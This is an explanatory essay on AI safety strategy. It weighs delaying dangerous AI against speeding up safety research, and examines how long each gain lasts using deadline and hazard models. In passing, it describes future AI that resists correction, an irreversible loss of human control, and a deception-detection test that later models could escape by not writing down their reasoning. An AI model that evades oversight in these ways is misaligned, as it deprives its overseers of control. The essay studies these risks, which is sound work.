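# Delaying AI or building up safety knowledge: how long each gain lasts

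## Buying time and speeding up safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, detect when they do not, and limit the resulting harm. Some of this work concerns systems already in use, but much of it concerns future systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them and be capable enough to resist correction. When developers build such systems, they can only use the safety methods that exist by then, so it matters whether the research is done first.

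People who want safety methods to arrive before dangerous AI have two broad options. The first is delay, which means making dangerous AI arrive later than it otherwise would. Forms of restraint that could cause a delay include a company pausing its own training runs, a legislature capping the size of models, or governments signing a treaty. The second option is safety acceleration, which means producing safety knowledge (the stock of methods and findings that lower the danger of AI systems) faster than would otherwise happen. More researchers, more computing power for their experiments, and AI systems that do part of the research could all contribute. Money and skilled people are scarce, so anyone with either has to decide how much to devote to each option.

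### The deadline as an inequality

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the basic thought in four words: "Safety progress takes time." He works at the AI company Anthropic, though he writes for himself, and he adds that the point holds even if AI systems end up doing most of the research. A deadline model turns the thought into arithmetic. Let W be the safety research still needed, measured in years of work at today's rate, and let T be the number of years until AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. Research finishes in time if

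W ≤ T.

A delay of m years moves the deadline to T + m. If research runs faster by a fraction s, each calendar year yields 1 + s years' worth of work. With both changes in place from the start, the condition becomes

W ≤ (1 + s) × (T + m).

Suppose safety needs 12 years of work at today's rate and dangerous AI is 10 years off. Research would then finish two years too late. A two-year delay would close the gap. So would a 20 percent faster rate, since 10 years at 1.2 times today's rate produce 12 years' worth of work. A one-year delay combined with research about 9 percent faster would also be enough.

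When delay and safety research are both measured in years, the choice between them seems to depend only on price. The per-year comparison sets the cost of a year of delay against the cost of an extra year's worth of research and favours whichever is cheaper. For example, if a year of delay cost $10 billion and an extra year's worth of research cost $3 billion (both figures are invented), closing a two-year gap would cost $20 billion through delay and $6 billion through research.

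In the inequality, delay and acceleration multiply each other, so a two-year delay adds more work if the field is already working 20 percent faster (together they yield 14.4 years of work, rather than the 14 that simple addition would give). Acceleration also has to start early, whereas a two-year delay still adds two years if it takes effect in the ninth year. If research continues at its current rate for the first five years, seven years of work remain for the last five, and the rate must rise by 40 percent to finish on time.

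Treating the deadline as a single date is a simplification. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on the case for and against a race to build human-level AI, discusses a toy model by Carlsmith in which the deadline keeps moving. Safety research widens the range of capability that developers can handle safely, capability research pushes the frontier outward, and danger begins when the frontier leaves the safe range. Faster development then leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, and the shortfalls add up. W is at least as hard to estimate as T. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents one of several models that replace the deadline with a danger that accumulates each month and a growing stock of safety knowledge. Its central unknown is how much protection a month of research provides, which nobody has measured.

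### What a delay is worth to a whole field

Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed using both options together in *Existential Risks*. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. He arrived at the idea because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) later developed the idea in *Differential technology development* as a consideration for governing innovation. They used low-emission energy as an example of how the relative timing of technologies can reduce harm.

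Bostrom's principle doesn't specify how much slowing one thing is worth compared with speeding up another. An argument about this began in November 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published a forum post titled *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They wanted 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers (those who work on giving AI systems the intended goals) to work on buying time, up from the roughly 20 percent who they thought already did. "Buying time" covered outreach to AI companies, tests that might lead a company to hold back a model, and papers that turn abstract worries about AI into concrete demonstrations. They roughly estimated that an hour spent this way would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of alignment research, though they were already revising that figure when they published it.

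Larsen and colleagues' main reason was that a delay gives extra time to everyone in the field, including its best people, whom they thought plausibly 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. They also argued that a year added just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than an earlier one, because the field will be larger, know more about its problem and be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones. If AI assistants can help by then, they guessed, a year of research might be worth five to ten times a year of research in 2022. Some work is also serial, meaning that one step can't begin until the previous one has produced a result. If that is the bottleneck, 20 percent more researchers will not produce 20 percent more progress, and a two-year delay will help more than the 20 percent speedup that would otherwise match it.

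A commenter who posts as Emrik reduced the multiplier to a formula. Say an average researcher does x units of work a year and n years remain. By staying in research, that person contributes x × n. Someone who instead uses those years to delay dangerous AI by m years gives m more years to all p researchers in the field, a contribution of x × m × p. Buying time therefore comes out ahead whenever

m × p > n.

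With 300 researchers, a common estimate for the field at the time, and ten years to go, m has to exceed one thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. This is a surprisingly low threshold for ten years of one person's work. It falls further as the field grows, and an additional researcher probably adds less to a large field than to a small one.

In the earlier example, a gap of two years for a field of 300 is 600 researcher-years of work. Sixty recruits, the 20 percent increase, could do that work over ten years. If they worked on restraint instead, they would together have to produce two years of delay, which is again 12 days each.

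Emrik called the formula naive because it treats the two kinds of work as independent when each probably helps the other, and later added a note expressing less optimism. A larger problem is that the formula gives the delay a person needs to produce, but not whether one person can produce it. Linch, another commenter, addressed that question the next day, estimating that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Linch argued that, on a naive view, buying time would therefore be 100 times less efficient than alignment research, and only someone with an enormous comparative advantage in it should choose it.

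The two calculations are consistent. Holding up 30,000 people for 12 days holds up about 1,000 person-years of work. Someone working for ten years to achieve that would have to offset 100 capability researchers throughout, which is where Linch's factor of 100 comes from. Persuading engineers one at a time is unlikely to do this. A test that leads a large company to postpone a model might, as might a law that binds every company, because neither requires persuading each engineer.

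One person in the discussion disputed the headcounts, suggesting that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 advancing capabilities. That keeps the ratio at 100 but leaves 270 alignment people free to influence the 3,000, or about eleven capability researchers each. Another replied that the number of capability researchers should drop out of the comparison, since it lowers the chance of success for both kinds of work. That seems right about what a given delay is worth once somebody has secured it, but it leaves out the effort of securing it. People who earn their living from AI progress have reason to resist a slowdown, and much less reason to resist a cheap safety method they can add to their own systems. A comment under the original post similarly objected that delay requires many actors to stop doing something they have incentives to do, while a small research field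 is fairly easy to double.

Another worry was that m could be negative. Habryka, one of the post's sharper critics, thought that telling people how powerful AI will become mostly makes them keener to help build it, so many attempts to buy time would bring the deadline closer. The formula still works if m is negative, but it gives a loss instead of a gain.

### Counting the cost of delay in other risks

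The forum argument priced delay in researchers' time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, priced it in other dangers. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and AI far more intelligent than people might help to prevent some of them. Every year without it then has a cost. (Bostrom had made a similar point in 2002, when he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early.)

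McAleese guesses that if someone had created a superintelligent AI in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been 50 percent. He chose a figure between 10 percent, an earlier estimate for the whole century that assumes serious safety work, and 90 percent, his estimate for a world with no safety work. He then assumes that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Under these assumptions, a one-year delay reduces AI risk by one percentage point.

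To estimate how much risk a year's delay adds, McAleese borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up for as long as the world is exposed to them. Step risks come all at once with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. McAleese adds up the state risks and gets about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 300 times less than the percentage point gained by waiting. He concludes that if those were the only other dangers, humanity could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

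Other step risks make the case closer. Engineered pandemics and other hazards of future technology come to about 8 percent over the century in his sum, not far below the 10 percent for AI. He defends his guess of one point a year on the ground that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so that an estimate within a factor of ten will do. That is a fair defence where the margin is 300 to 1. It is much weaker against the other step risks. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent comes to 0.08 points a year, and if research really removes only a tenth of a point a year, the advantage of waiting nearly vanishes. (Spreading a step risk evenly is crude, since it arrives with a particular technology, but it gives the scale.)

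McAleese counts safety research among the actions that are very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios. He does not include slowing AI down, because risks from other technologies could grow in the meantime, and a larger supply of cheap hardware could put dangerous AI within reach of more groups.

### The assumption that a year gained stays gained

All of these calculations assume that the gains last. In the inequality, m and s keep their full value until the deadline. Emrik's formula credits the whole field with m extra years and subtracts nothing afterwards. In McAleese's model, each year of waiting permanently takes a point off the risk. Yet governments can lift restraint early, developers can make up lost ground once it ends, and safety findings can go out of date or turn out to be what someone else would soon have found. None of the calculations includes these losses. AI Impacts'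 *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to a slowdown, the possibility that faster progress now forces slower progress later. The same mechanism in reverse, with slower progress now allowing faster progress later, would undo part of any delay.

The losses matter even in the simplest case. If a two-year delay shrinks to one year by the time dangerous AI arrives, the research in the example is a year short, and the remaining year of delay has taken twice the resources estimated for it. Resources spent on a finding that researchers have stopped using by then have likewise achieved less than estimated.

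Intuitively, the gains from safety research seem to last longer than those from delay, because delays tend to break down when people stop agreeing to restraint, while a published finding remains available for others to build on. A commenter on the buying-time post raised a similar point, asking how the multiplier accounts for an early idea that makes everyone who learns it a little more efficient, and so compounds over time. If this intuition is right, the per-year comparison overrates delay. But it holds only if restraint usually fails before the extra time is needed and safety findings usually remain useful until then. Carlsmith gives some reason for caution on both sides, since he thinks even temporary restraint can make a significant difference but rejects the view that safety researchers should all but abandon technical work to campaign for it.

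## What it means for either gain to last

A year gained in 2026 is useful only if some of it is left when dangerous AI arrives. It can be lost in several ways, which affect delay and safety research differently.

### How a delay shrinks

Reversal happens when restraint ends earlier than planned or needed. Suppose a legislature caps the size of AI models for four years, and a new majority repeals the cap after one. Developers can then build larger models three years earlier than planned. Restraint can also end on schedule but too soon. If several companies agree to a six-month pause and nobody proposes another when it expires, no one has broken the agreement, but the delay stops growing even if the safety research is unfinished. Failure to renew is also a reversal, and it requires no action from the people who want it.

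Catch-up is faster progress after restraint ends, which cancels part of the delay. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while chip makers keep improving their hardware. Developers then resume with better chips and reach the dangerous level only one year later than they otherwise would have. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum thread about a strategy statement from OpenAI, one commenter reasoned that if everyone stopped working on human-level AI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that such a system could probably run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop. Computing power that builds up unused in this way is usually called a compute overhang.

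Catch-up isn't inevitable, though. Suppose AI capability C grows in proportion to its own level and depends on nothing else, so that C(t) = C₀e^(kt). It reaches a dangerous level C* after

T = ln(C*/C₀) / k

years. If restraint freezes C for m years, growth later resumes from the same point at the same rate, and danger arrives at T + m. The whole delay survives.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, warned in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that small early advances in capability can have large later effects. A commenter responded with the equivalent argument about speeding AI up: under exponential growth, an advance brings the deadline forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. To catch up after a period of restraint, developers need something more than exponential growth, such as chips, money or trained people that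 accumulate during the restraint and can be put to use once it ends.

### How a research gain shrinks

A finding becomes obsolete when AI systems change and it stops being useful. For example, a test that detects deception by examining a model's written reasoning will stop working if later models no longer write their reasoning down. *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, a forum post about one researcher's plans, describes alignment work done before human-level AI is imminent as "largely practice for alignment work later". If that's right, many of today's findings will not last, but the skill researchers gain by producing them might.

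Replaceability is the degree to which others would have made the same finding before the deadline anyway. Conjecture's post gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that the more important the technique became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it. He was explaining why safety researchers' work on it had done little to speed up AI, but the same reasoning reduces the credit they can take for any safety benefit.

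Conjecture objected that an idea can be obvious to one researcher without being obvious to everyone. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to work through a problem in steps, fits this point, though the post discusses it in a separate argument about unused capabilities. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. If useful ideas often go unnoticed for that long, safety findings are less replaceable than they look in hindsight.

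The remaining way to lose a gain in safety knowledge is to not use it. A company might know about a monitoring method that catches dangerous behaviour but leave it switched off because it slows the product down. The method then protects no one, even though the finding is still correct and nobody else has made it redundant.

### Research done under restraint

Ending a restraint on AI development does not undo the time researchers have already spent working under it. If a two-year pause collapses after one year, the field still has everything it learned in that year, and those findings last as long as any others of the same kind.

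This also means obsolescence affects both options. In the earlier example, 12 years of work had to be done in 10, and either a two-year delay or a 20 percent faster rate closed the gap. The table shows what happens if half of the delay is lost, and if a tenth of all findings are obsolete by the deadline.

| | Years' worth of work done | Still useful if a tenth goes stale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 10 | 9.0 |
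| Two-year delay, all of it surviving | 12 | 10.8 |
| Two-year delay, half given back | 11 | 9.9 |
| Research 20 percent faster | 12 | 10.8 |

Obsolescence alone gives no reason to prefer one option, but it means both require more work. The field now has to do about 13.3 years' worth of work for 12 years' worth to remain useful. That would take a delay of three years and four months, or research a third faster than today's. The options differ because of the year that developers win back, which removes 0.9 years of useful work after accounting for obsolescence.

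A flat loss of one tenth leaves out the effect of timing. Findings go stale because AI systems change, so a finding made shortly before the deadline loses less of its value. Suppose each finding loses 2 percent of its original value for every year of AI progress that follows it (an invented rate), and suppose a pause stops AI progress completely. Research that runs 20 percent faster for the whole ten years then leaves 10.8 years' worth of useful work, and a 40 percent speedup confined to the last five years leaves 10.9. A two-year pause just before the deadline leaves 11.0, because findings made during it lose no value by then. The same pause at the start leaves only 10.6, because its findings lose value over ten years of progress.

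On these numbers, when the additional work happens matters more than which option made it possible. But the advantage of a late pause depends on what developers do when it ends. If they make a sudden leap, the dangerous system may be quite unlike the ones researchers studied during the pause, and the newest findings could become outdated almost at once.

### Which years developers win back

Researchers keep what they learned during a pause, but if AI development then speeds up to make up for lost time, they have fewer later years in which to learn more. If those later years would have been more productive than the pause, counting the calendar years of delay that remain after catch-up overstates the delay's value.

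Christiano gave a simple version of the trade in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He thought faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because investment, hardware, training people and building products also take time. The world would then lose one year now and regain half a year later. The gain would offset the loss if later years were twice as valuable as present ones.

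The same arithmetic works in reverse for a delay. Let g be the share of the delay that catch-up removes, and let r be the value of a late year of safety research relative to an early one. An early delay of m years is worth

m × (1 − g × r)

early years. With g at one half and r at 2, the result is zero. A two-year pause would still postpone dangerous AI by a year, but the field would have exchanged one good late year for two early ones worth half as much each. If late years are worth three times as much, the pause does harm. A pause close to the deadline avoids this problem because the years it adds are late years too. It is worth m × r × (1 − g), which stays positive unless developers win back everything, and they have less time in which to do so.

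The answer then depends on g and r, and Christiano gave opinions about both, not measurements. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although he put the average difference lower. At a ratio of ten, an early delay would do harm if developers later made up more than a tenth of it. Yet Christiano judged that faster AI progress was probably harmful on balance by 2023, and had been since around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind, because good safety work might turn out to have begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

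Another commenter thought Christiano was probably right that faster progress now means slower progress later, but had some doubts. In preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, the commenter and colleagues had found no sign that a large advance changes the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If that held for AI, nearly all of a delay would last. The commenter warned that the dataset was small and the statistics far from rigorous, so this is weak evidence, but Christiano's half-year was only a guess. Later models use explicit assumptions about hardware and algorithms to calculate how much of a delay lasts.

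### A lasting finding can be a temporary gain

The value of safety acceleration has a similar complication. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. The discovery is therefore worth only as much as having the information sooner, which can be much less than the information itself is worth. A mathematician who solves a famous problem may show great skill but do the world little good if someone else was about to solve it. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* and defends most of it to colleagues he expects to be annoyed by it.

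A finding that never goes out of date can still be a temporary gain if others would have made it later. Suppose a new research group discovers a safety method in year 3 that others would have found in year 7. The group's gain lasts four years. If dangerous AI arrives in year 6, developers have the method only because of the group, but if it arrives in year 10, they would have had it anyway.

A lead that disappears before the deadline may still have been useful. Bostrom allowed that getting an answer slightly sooner can be immensely valuable if people use it at once, or build on it in further work that is itself important and urgent. *Superintelligence 29*, notes for an online reading group on his book, summarises him as placing AI safety among the subjects where early answers matter a lot. It adds that when one person solves a problem, whoever would have solved it later does something else.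 In the example, the people who would have found the method in year 7 can start on the next problem, so the field's total work still includes the new group's contribution.

Replaceability therefore reduces the gain most when people unknowingly duplicate work, or when the freed researchers have nothing useful to do next. If half of the two extra years' worth of work repeats what others go on to do anyway, acceleration yields 11 years of distinct work instead of 12. A delay that loses half its length to catch-up falls short by the same amount.

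Haggstrom noticed that judging each discovery separately can miss the value they have together. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that if neither group had existed, the world would have waited ten more years for a proof. Under Bostrom's rule, each proof is then worthless because the other would have arrived anyway, even though together they brought the result forward by ten years.

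The oddity matters less to someone deciding what to fund, who can't know in advance which group will succeed. If each group independently has a 50 percent chance of solving a safety problem before the deadline, adding a second group raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 percent, even though the second group will sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary.

A commenter under Haggstrom's post raised the more practical difficulty that the rule requires knowing when the world will need a result. The commenter's example was the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is about a century old and was used in Google's early search ranking. Proving it fifty years later would have done no harm, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. The need for most research is unclear, unlike the need for an Ebola treatment. Haggstrom agreed that such judgements are terribly hard, but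 replied that researchers have to choose their problems anyway.

### Work that survives a change of target

In a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that people are nearsighted about time, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Most of the risk from AI then seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done that early would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. It could address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, others might have done it anyway, or better tools might later have made it easier.

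Ord thought other kinds of early work, such as choosing a better direction for the field, improving people's skills and recruiting others who will recruit in turn, could be worth ten times more than later work. This work produces general resources, which people can redirect when they learn that the problem has changed. A trained researcher may therefore stay useful for longer than a finding, though this advantage also has limits, since a movement can collapse or its members can lose interest.

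Ord also counted serial work, one of Larsen and colleagues' arguments for buying time, as a reason to begin early. This was the point in his essay he was least certain about, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Commenters added that a research movement needs actual research to attract people, and that trying things teaches lessons that planning does not. Ord had partly allowed for this in the essay by accepting early research for its effects on the field's direction and growth.

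His argument is weaker for a deadline ten years away than for one thirty years away, because the target has less time to move and recruits have less time to become useful. Still, it means that "safety acceleration" covers investments with very different lifetimes. A grant for testing one model and a grant for training ten researchers might add the same amount of work this year but very different amounts in later years.

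### How long a gain has to last

In the simple deadline model, neither gain has to be permanent. If safety research finishes in year 12 and a cap on AI development collapses in year 13, the cap has held long enough. A finding that protects people from the first dangerous system but is useless a year later has also lasted long enough, if that system is the only test.

AI Impacts lists the objection that slowing AI is futile because everyone will probably die a few years later. In the model, this is correct unless the delay gives enough time to finish the research. If safety requires 12 years' worth of useful work, having 9.9 is no better than having 9.0. Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* why preventing such a catastrophe has effects that don't fade. An existential catastrophe could happen in our own time and would rule out any later recovery, but people acting together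 could prevent it. A measure that works for only a few years can therefore permanently change humanity's future.

The gain must also change the order in which safety and danger arrive. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), another essay by Ord, describes a burst of activity that puts every kind of progress a year ahead. He expects that lead to last, but whether it is good for humanity depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the cause is an asteroid, it would arrive on the same date as before, so people would get an extra year at the high standard of living they had reached by then. If the cause is a lethal invention, it would arrive a year sooner, and people would have one year less.

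If AI capability and safety research both move forward by a year, the deadline comes a year earlier and the gap between them stays the same. Restraint that slows both equally doesn't close the gap either, and this could happen because safety researchers often need advanced systems to study. OpenAI credited its best safety work to its most capable models in a statement that commenters discussed in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. A pause that withholds new models might therefore produce less than a year of useful research per year. Ord notes that when only some areas advance, the others may hold them back, and a safety field that gets ahead of AI may also have to wait for systems on which to test its ideas.

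Permanence becomes important again if danger continues after the deadline. Developers who survive their first dangerous system will probably build others, and a method that controlled the first may fail on the fifth. A finding that works on all of them reduces the risk each time. A completed delay moves the whole series to later dates but removes none of the risks, except through what people learned or built in the extra time. The longer the danger lasts, the more a durable finding is worth compared with a delay of fixed length. (Restraint that people keep renewing is different, since it can go on preventing the later systems.)

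Nobody knows how long either gain will have to last, because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to determine precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan their combined efforts around that uncertainty. A safety method that stays useful for five years would be enough if dangerous AI were three years away, but would be out of date if it were fifteen years away. Similarly, a five-year treaty signed today could hold back AI that was about to become dangerous, but if the danger was already fifteen years off, developers would have ten years to catch up after the treaty expired.

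## Models in which safety knowledge accumulates

The deadline inequality assigns no value to unfinished safety research. But unfinished research would probably prevent some disasters, and an AI system could cause one before it reached the level people had marked as dangerous. Economists who study environmental catastrophes model such risks with a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If safety research lowers the hazard a little at a time, a pause can be useful even if the research is unfinished when the pause ends. It still matters whether the findings stay useful, because most of the danger may come later, from much more capable systems.

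In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model in which safety knowledge accumulates. The model includes an explicit term for safety knowledge that stops being useful as AI advances, so it can show how much of a pause's benefit depends on how long that knowledge lasts.

### Two kinds of hazard and a stock of knowledge

The model covers a takeoff period in which AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves. Capability, F, is 0 when an AI can fully automate software engineering, and 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, developers get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is

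λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The terms in brackets follow Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks, applied to AI development. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of keeping a model of capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This danger depends on how far capability advances, so the equation multiplies k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt.

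A developer that moves at half speed and learns nothing about safety faces the same total step hazard, because each month carries half as much but there are twice as many months. Its total state hazard doubles, because it spends twice as long with each dangerous model. Slowing down therefore increases the risk unless something else improves. In one of Gan's tests, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

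What can make a slowdown worthwhile is S, the stock of safety knowledge. Gan measures it by its effect, so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard of every model, present and future. The stock grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y,

where σ is the knowledge that a month of research produces at the usual level of effort, and y adjusts for the share of computing power that goes to safety. In Gan's numerical scenario σ is 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year at the usual rate adds 1.03 to the stock and multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

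Raising the share of computing power devoted to safety has steeply diminishing returns for the learning multiplier y. Half of the usual learning needs none of this computing power, because developers also learn from studying the models they have released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, which is normally 5 percent. Doubling that share speeds up learning by 21 percent, and devoting all computing power to safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Delay has no such limit, since each extra month adds a full month of research. Gan offers these values as illustrations, and they favour delay over safety acceleration.

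### How a pause takes the risk from 75 to 40 percent

Hazards add up over time. If the total over the whole period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total of 1.386. Gan's scenario starts from that figure. Most of the danger comes late, with three quarters of the total falling in the last three months, when AI covers the upper half of the capability range. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the beginning to 1.20 at the end. (A rate can exceed 1. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.)

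Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start, continue safety research at its usual rate, and then develop AI along the same path as before. The year's research multiplies the later hazard by 0.36, which reduces the total from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018 because people keep using the existing model while they wait. The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

Both percentages are inputs to the model, taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. Gan chose σ so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40 percent figure. The fall is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would help this much, but Gan can use it to work out what the group's judgments imply for other pauses.

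The group gave its figures "for the sake of example", and its 40 percent was for a different policy. Under that policy, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and the government would cap it. In the example, three leading companies each incur an average risk of about 1 percent a month. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down, but it could also withdraw a misbehaving model, adopt a safer design or pay for closer monitoring. If these other measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, Gan's fit overstates the effect of safety research.

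### The value of one more month

Once σ is fixed, Gan can calculate whether a further month of pause is worthwhile at any date. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, let m be the knowledge that a month of pause adds, and let w be the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. A short pause removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead and adds w, so the value of a month is

v = m × A − w.

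At the start, a month's research reduces danger by 0.0861 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and waiting adds 0.002, so the net value is 0.117. By month 15.1, capability is halfway to its final level and three quarters of the danger still lies ahead, so a month's research would reduce danger by about 0.09. But the current model is now much more dangerous, and waiting adds about 0.05. From month 15.9 onwards, the net value is negative because waiting adds more danger than the research removes.

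Each successive month of a pause lowers the total hazard by less, because the hazard it acts on has already shrunk. The first month lowers it by 0.117, and a full 12-month pause lowers it by about 7.5 times as much, or roughly 0.875.

The value of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. If they move the computing power for capability research into safety, they learn 2.16 times as fast, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If they use all their computing power to serve customers, they learn at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. A pause in which nobody learns anything has no benefit if development then continues at its old pace, but it still adds w for each month of waiting.

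Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a simpler model with the same trade-off, which Damon Binder posted on a forum in 2021. Binder weighs a background danger that builds up every year against a single risk taken when the advanced AI is deployed. If the background danger is b a year and the deployment risk at time t is p(t), the chance of surviving both is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

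This is highest when the chance of a safe deployment is growing by a proportion b each year. On McAleese's guesses, research would raise that chance by about 2 percent a year, far more than his background danger, so waiting is better. In Binder's model, AI poses no danger until deployment, so it makes no difference whether a finding comes early or late. Gan spreads the danger across all of development, so an early finding can reduce more of it.

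### When knowledge goes out of date

So far, a finding made with the first model protects people just as well from the last. To allow for obsolescence, Gan adds a loss term:

dS/dt = σ × y − d × dF/dt × S.

Knowledge now becomes outdated as AI capability rises. When capability rises by ΔF, a fraction e^(−d × ΔF) of the existing stock remains useful. If d is 0.69, half of what developers knew at the start is still useful at the end. No knowledge becomes outdated during a pause, because capability isn't changing.

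Losing half the stock of safety knowledge removes more than half of the protection. A 12-month pause that moves capability computing into safety adds about 2.23 to S, which divides the hazard of later models by roughly nine. If only half of that knowledge survives to the last models, which carry most of the danger, it divides their hazard by about three, leaving them three times as hazardous as with full retention.

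Gan calculated the effect of such a pause in four cases, rescaling the hazards in each so that the risk without a pause was 75 percent.

| Research productivity at the end, relative to the start | Share of knowledge kept | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once (points) | Fall in risk at the best start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
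| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

If all the safety knowledge lasts, the year-long pause lowers the risk by about 60 percentage points, to 15 percent. If half of it becomes outdated, the pause lowers the risk by about 44 points, to 31 percent. The benefit shrinks by about a quarter, rather than half, because the knowledge is lost gradually and the first findings reduce risk more than later ones. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how much safety knowledge remains useful, even if the delay lasts its full length.

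Obsolescence favoured a late pause in the earlier example, and rising productivity strengthens the case for one. But developers who pause late go without the extra protection until then, and they spend the pause with a more dangerous model. In Gan's scenario these effects nearly cancel. Obsolescence alone moves the best start to month 2.1 and improves the result by 0.03 points. The best start moves to month 9.2 only when half the knowledge goes stale and productivity also triples, and pausing then improves the result by about three points. Even at month 9.2, capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, so developers would be pausing well before their systems became most dangerous.

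The best date to start the pause is sensitive to the length of the takeoff period. If takeoff lasts 36 months, losing half the knowledge is enough to move the best start to month 21.3, although waiting until then gains only about one point. If productivity is also tripled, the best start is month 26.1 and the gain is about six points. In both versions, the date of the pause matters less than whether the knowledge survives.

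Loss of knowledge has a larger effect if a regulator wants to limit the danger in every month. The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month across all companies, and the regulator can delay for 12 months before a rival might take the lead. A pause at the start, followed by normal development, would have to last 17.2 months to keep later models under the ceiling. If half the knowledge goes stale, the pause would have to last 35.5 months, even if productivity triples along the way.

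Gan found a stricter policy that fits within the year. For 12 months, developers put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop AI at the original pace with a small share of their growing computing power and use the rest for safety research. If none of the safety knowledge goes stale, this works as long as research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. If half of it goes stale, the minimum rises to 1.07, so the policy fails at the fitted value.

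### How loss affects safety acceleration

The stock S also grows faster if developers add safety research without slowing anything down. Gan separately compared a pause that includes extra safety work with a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety and causes no delay. The pause lowers the risk by 54.8 points with full retention and by 41.9 points when half the knowledge goes stale. These reductions are smaller than in the table above because developers make up some of the time afterwards. The rule lowers the risk by 29.1 and 21.3 points, respectively. Obsolescence removes roughly a quarter of each option's benefit, so here too it barely changes how they compare.

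Lower research productivity changes the results more. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, the pause still lowers the risk by 35.0 points, but the rule without delay lowers it by only 14.9, about half of its original benefit. If research produces nothing, the rule leaves the risk unchanged and customers lose some service.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers two sources of computing power for the extra research. It can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays AI. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and the computing power goes to safety research, with more of the work done early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying AI. The best rule Gan tested that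 also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

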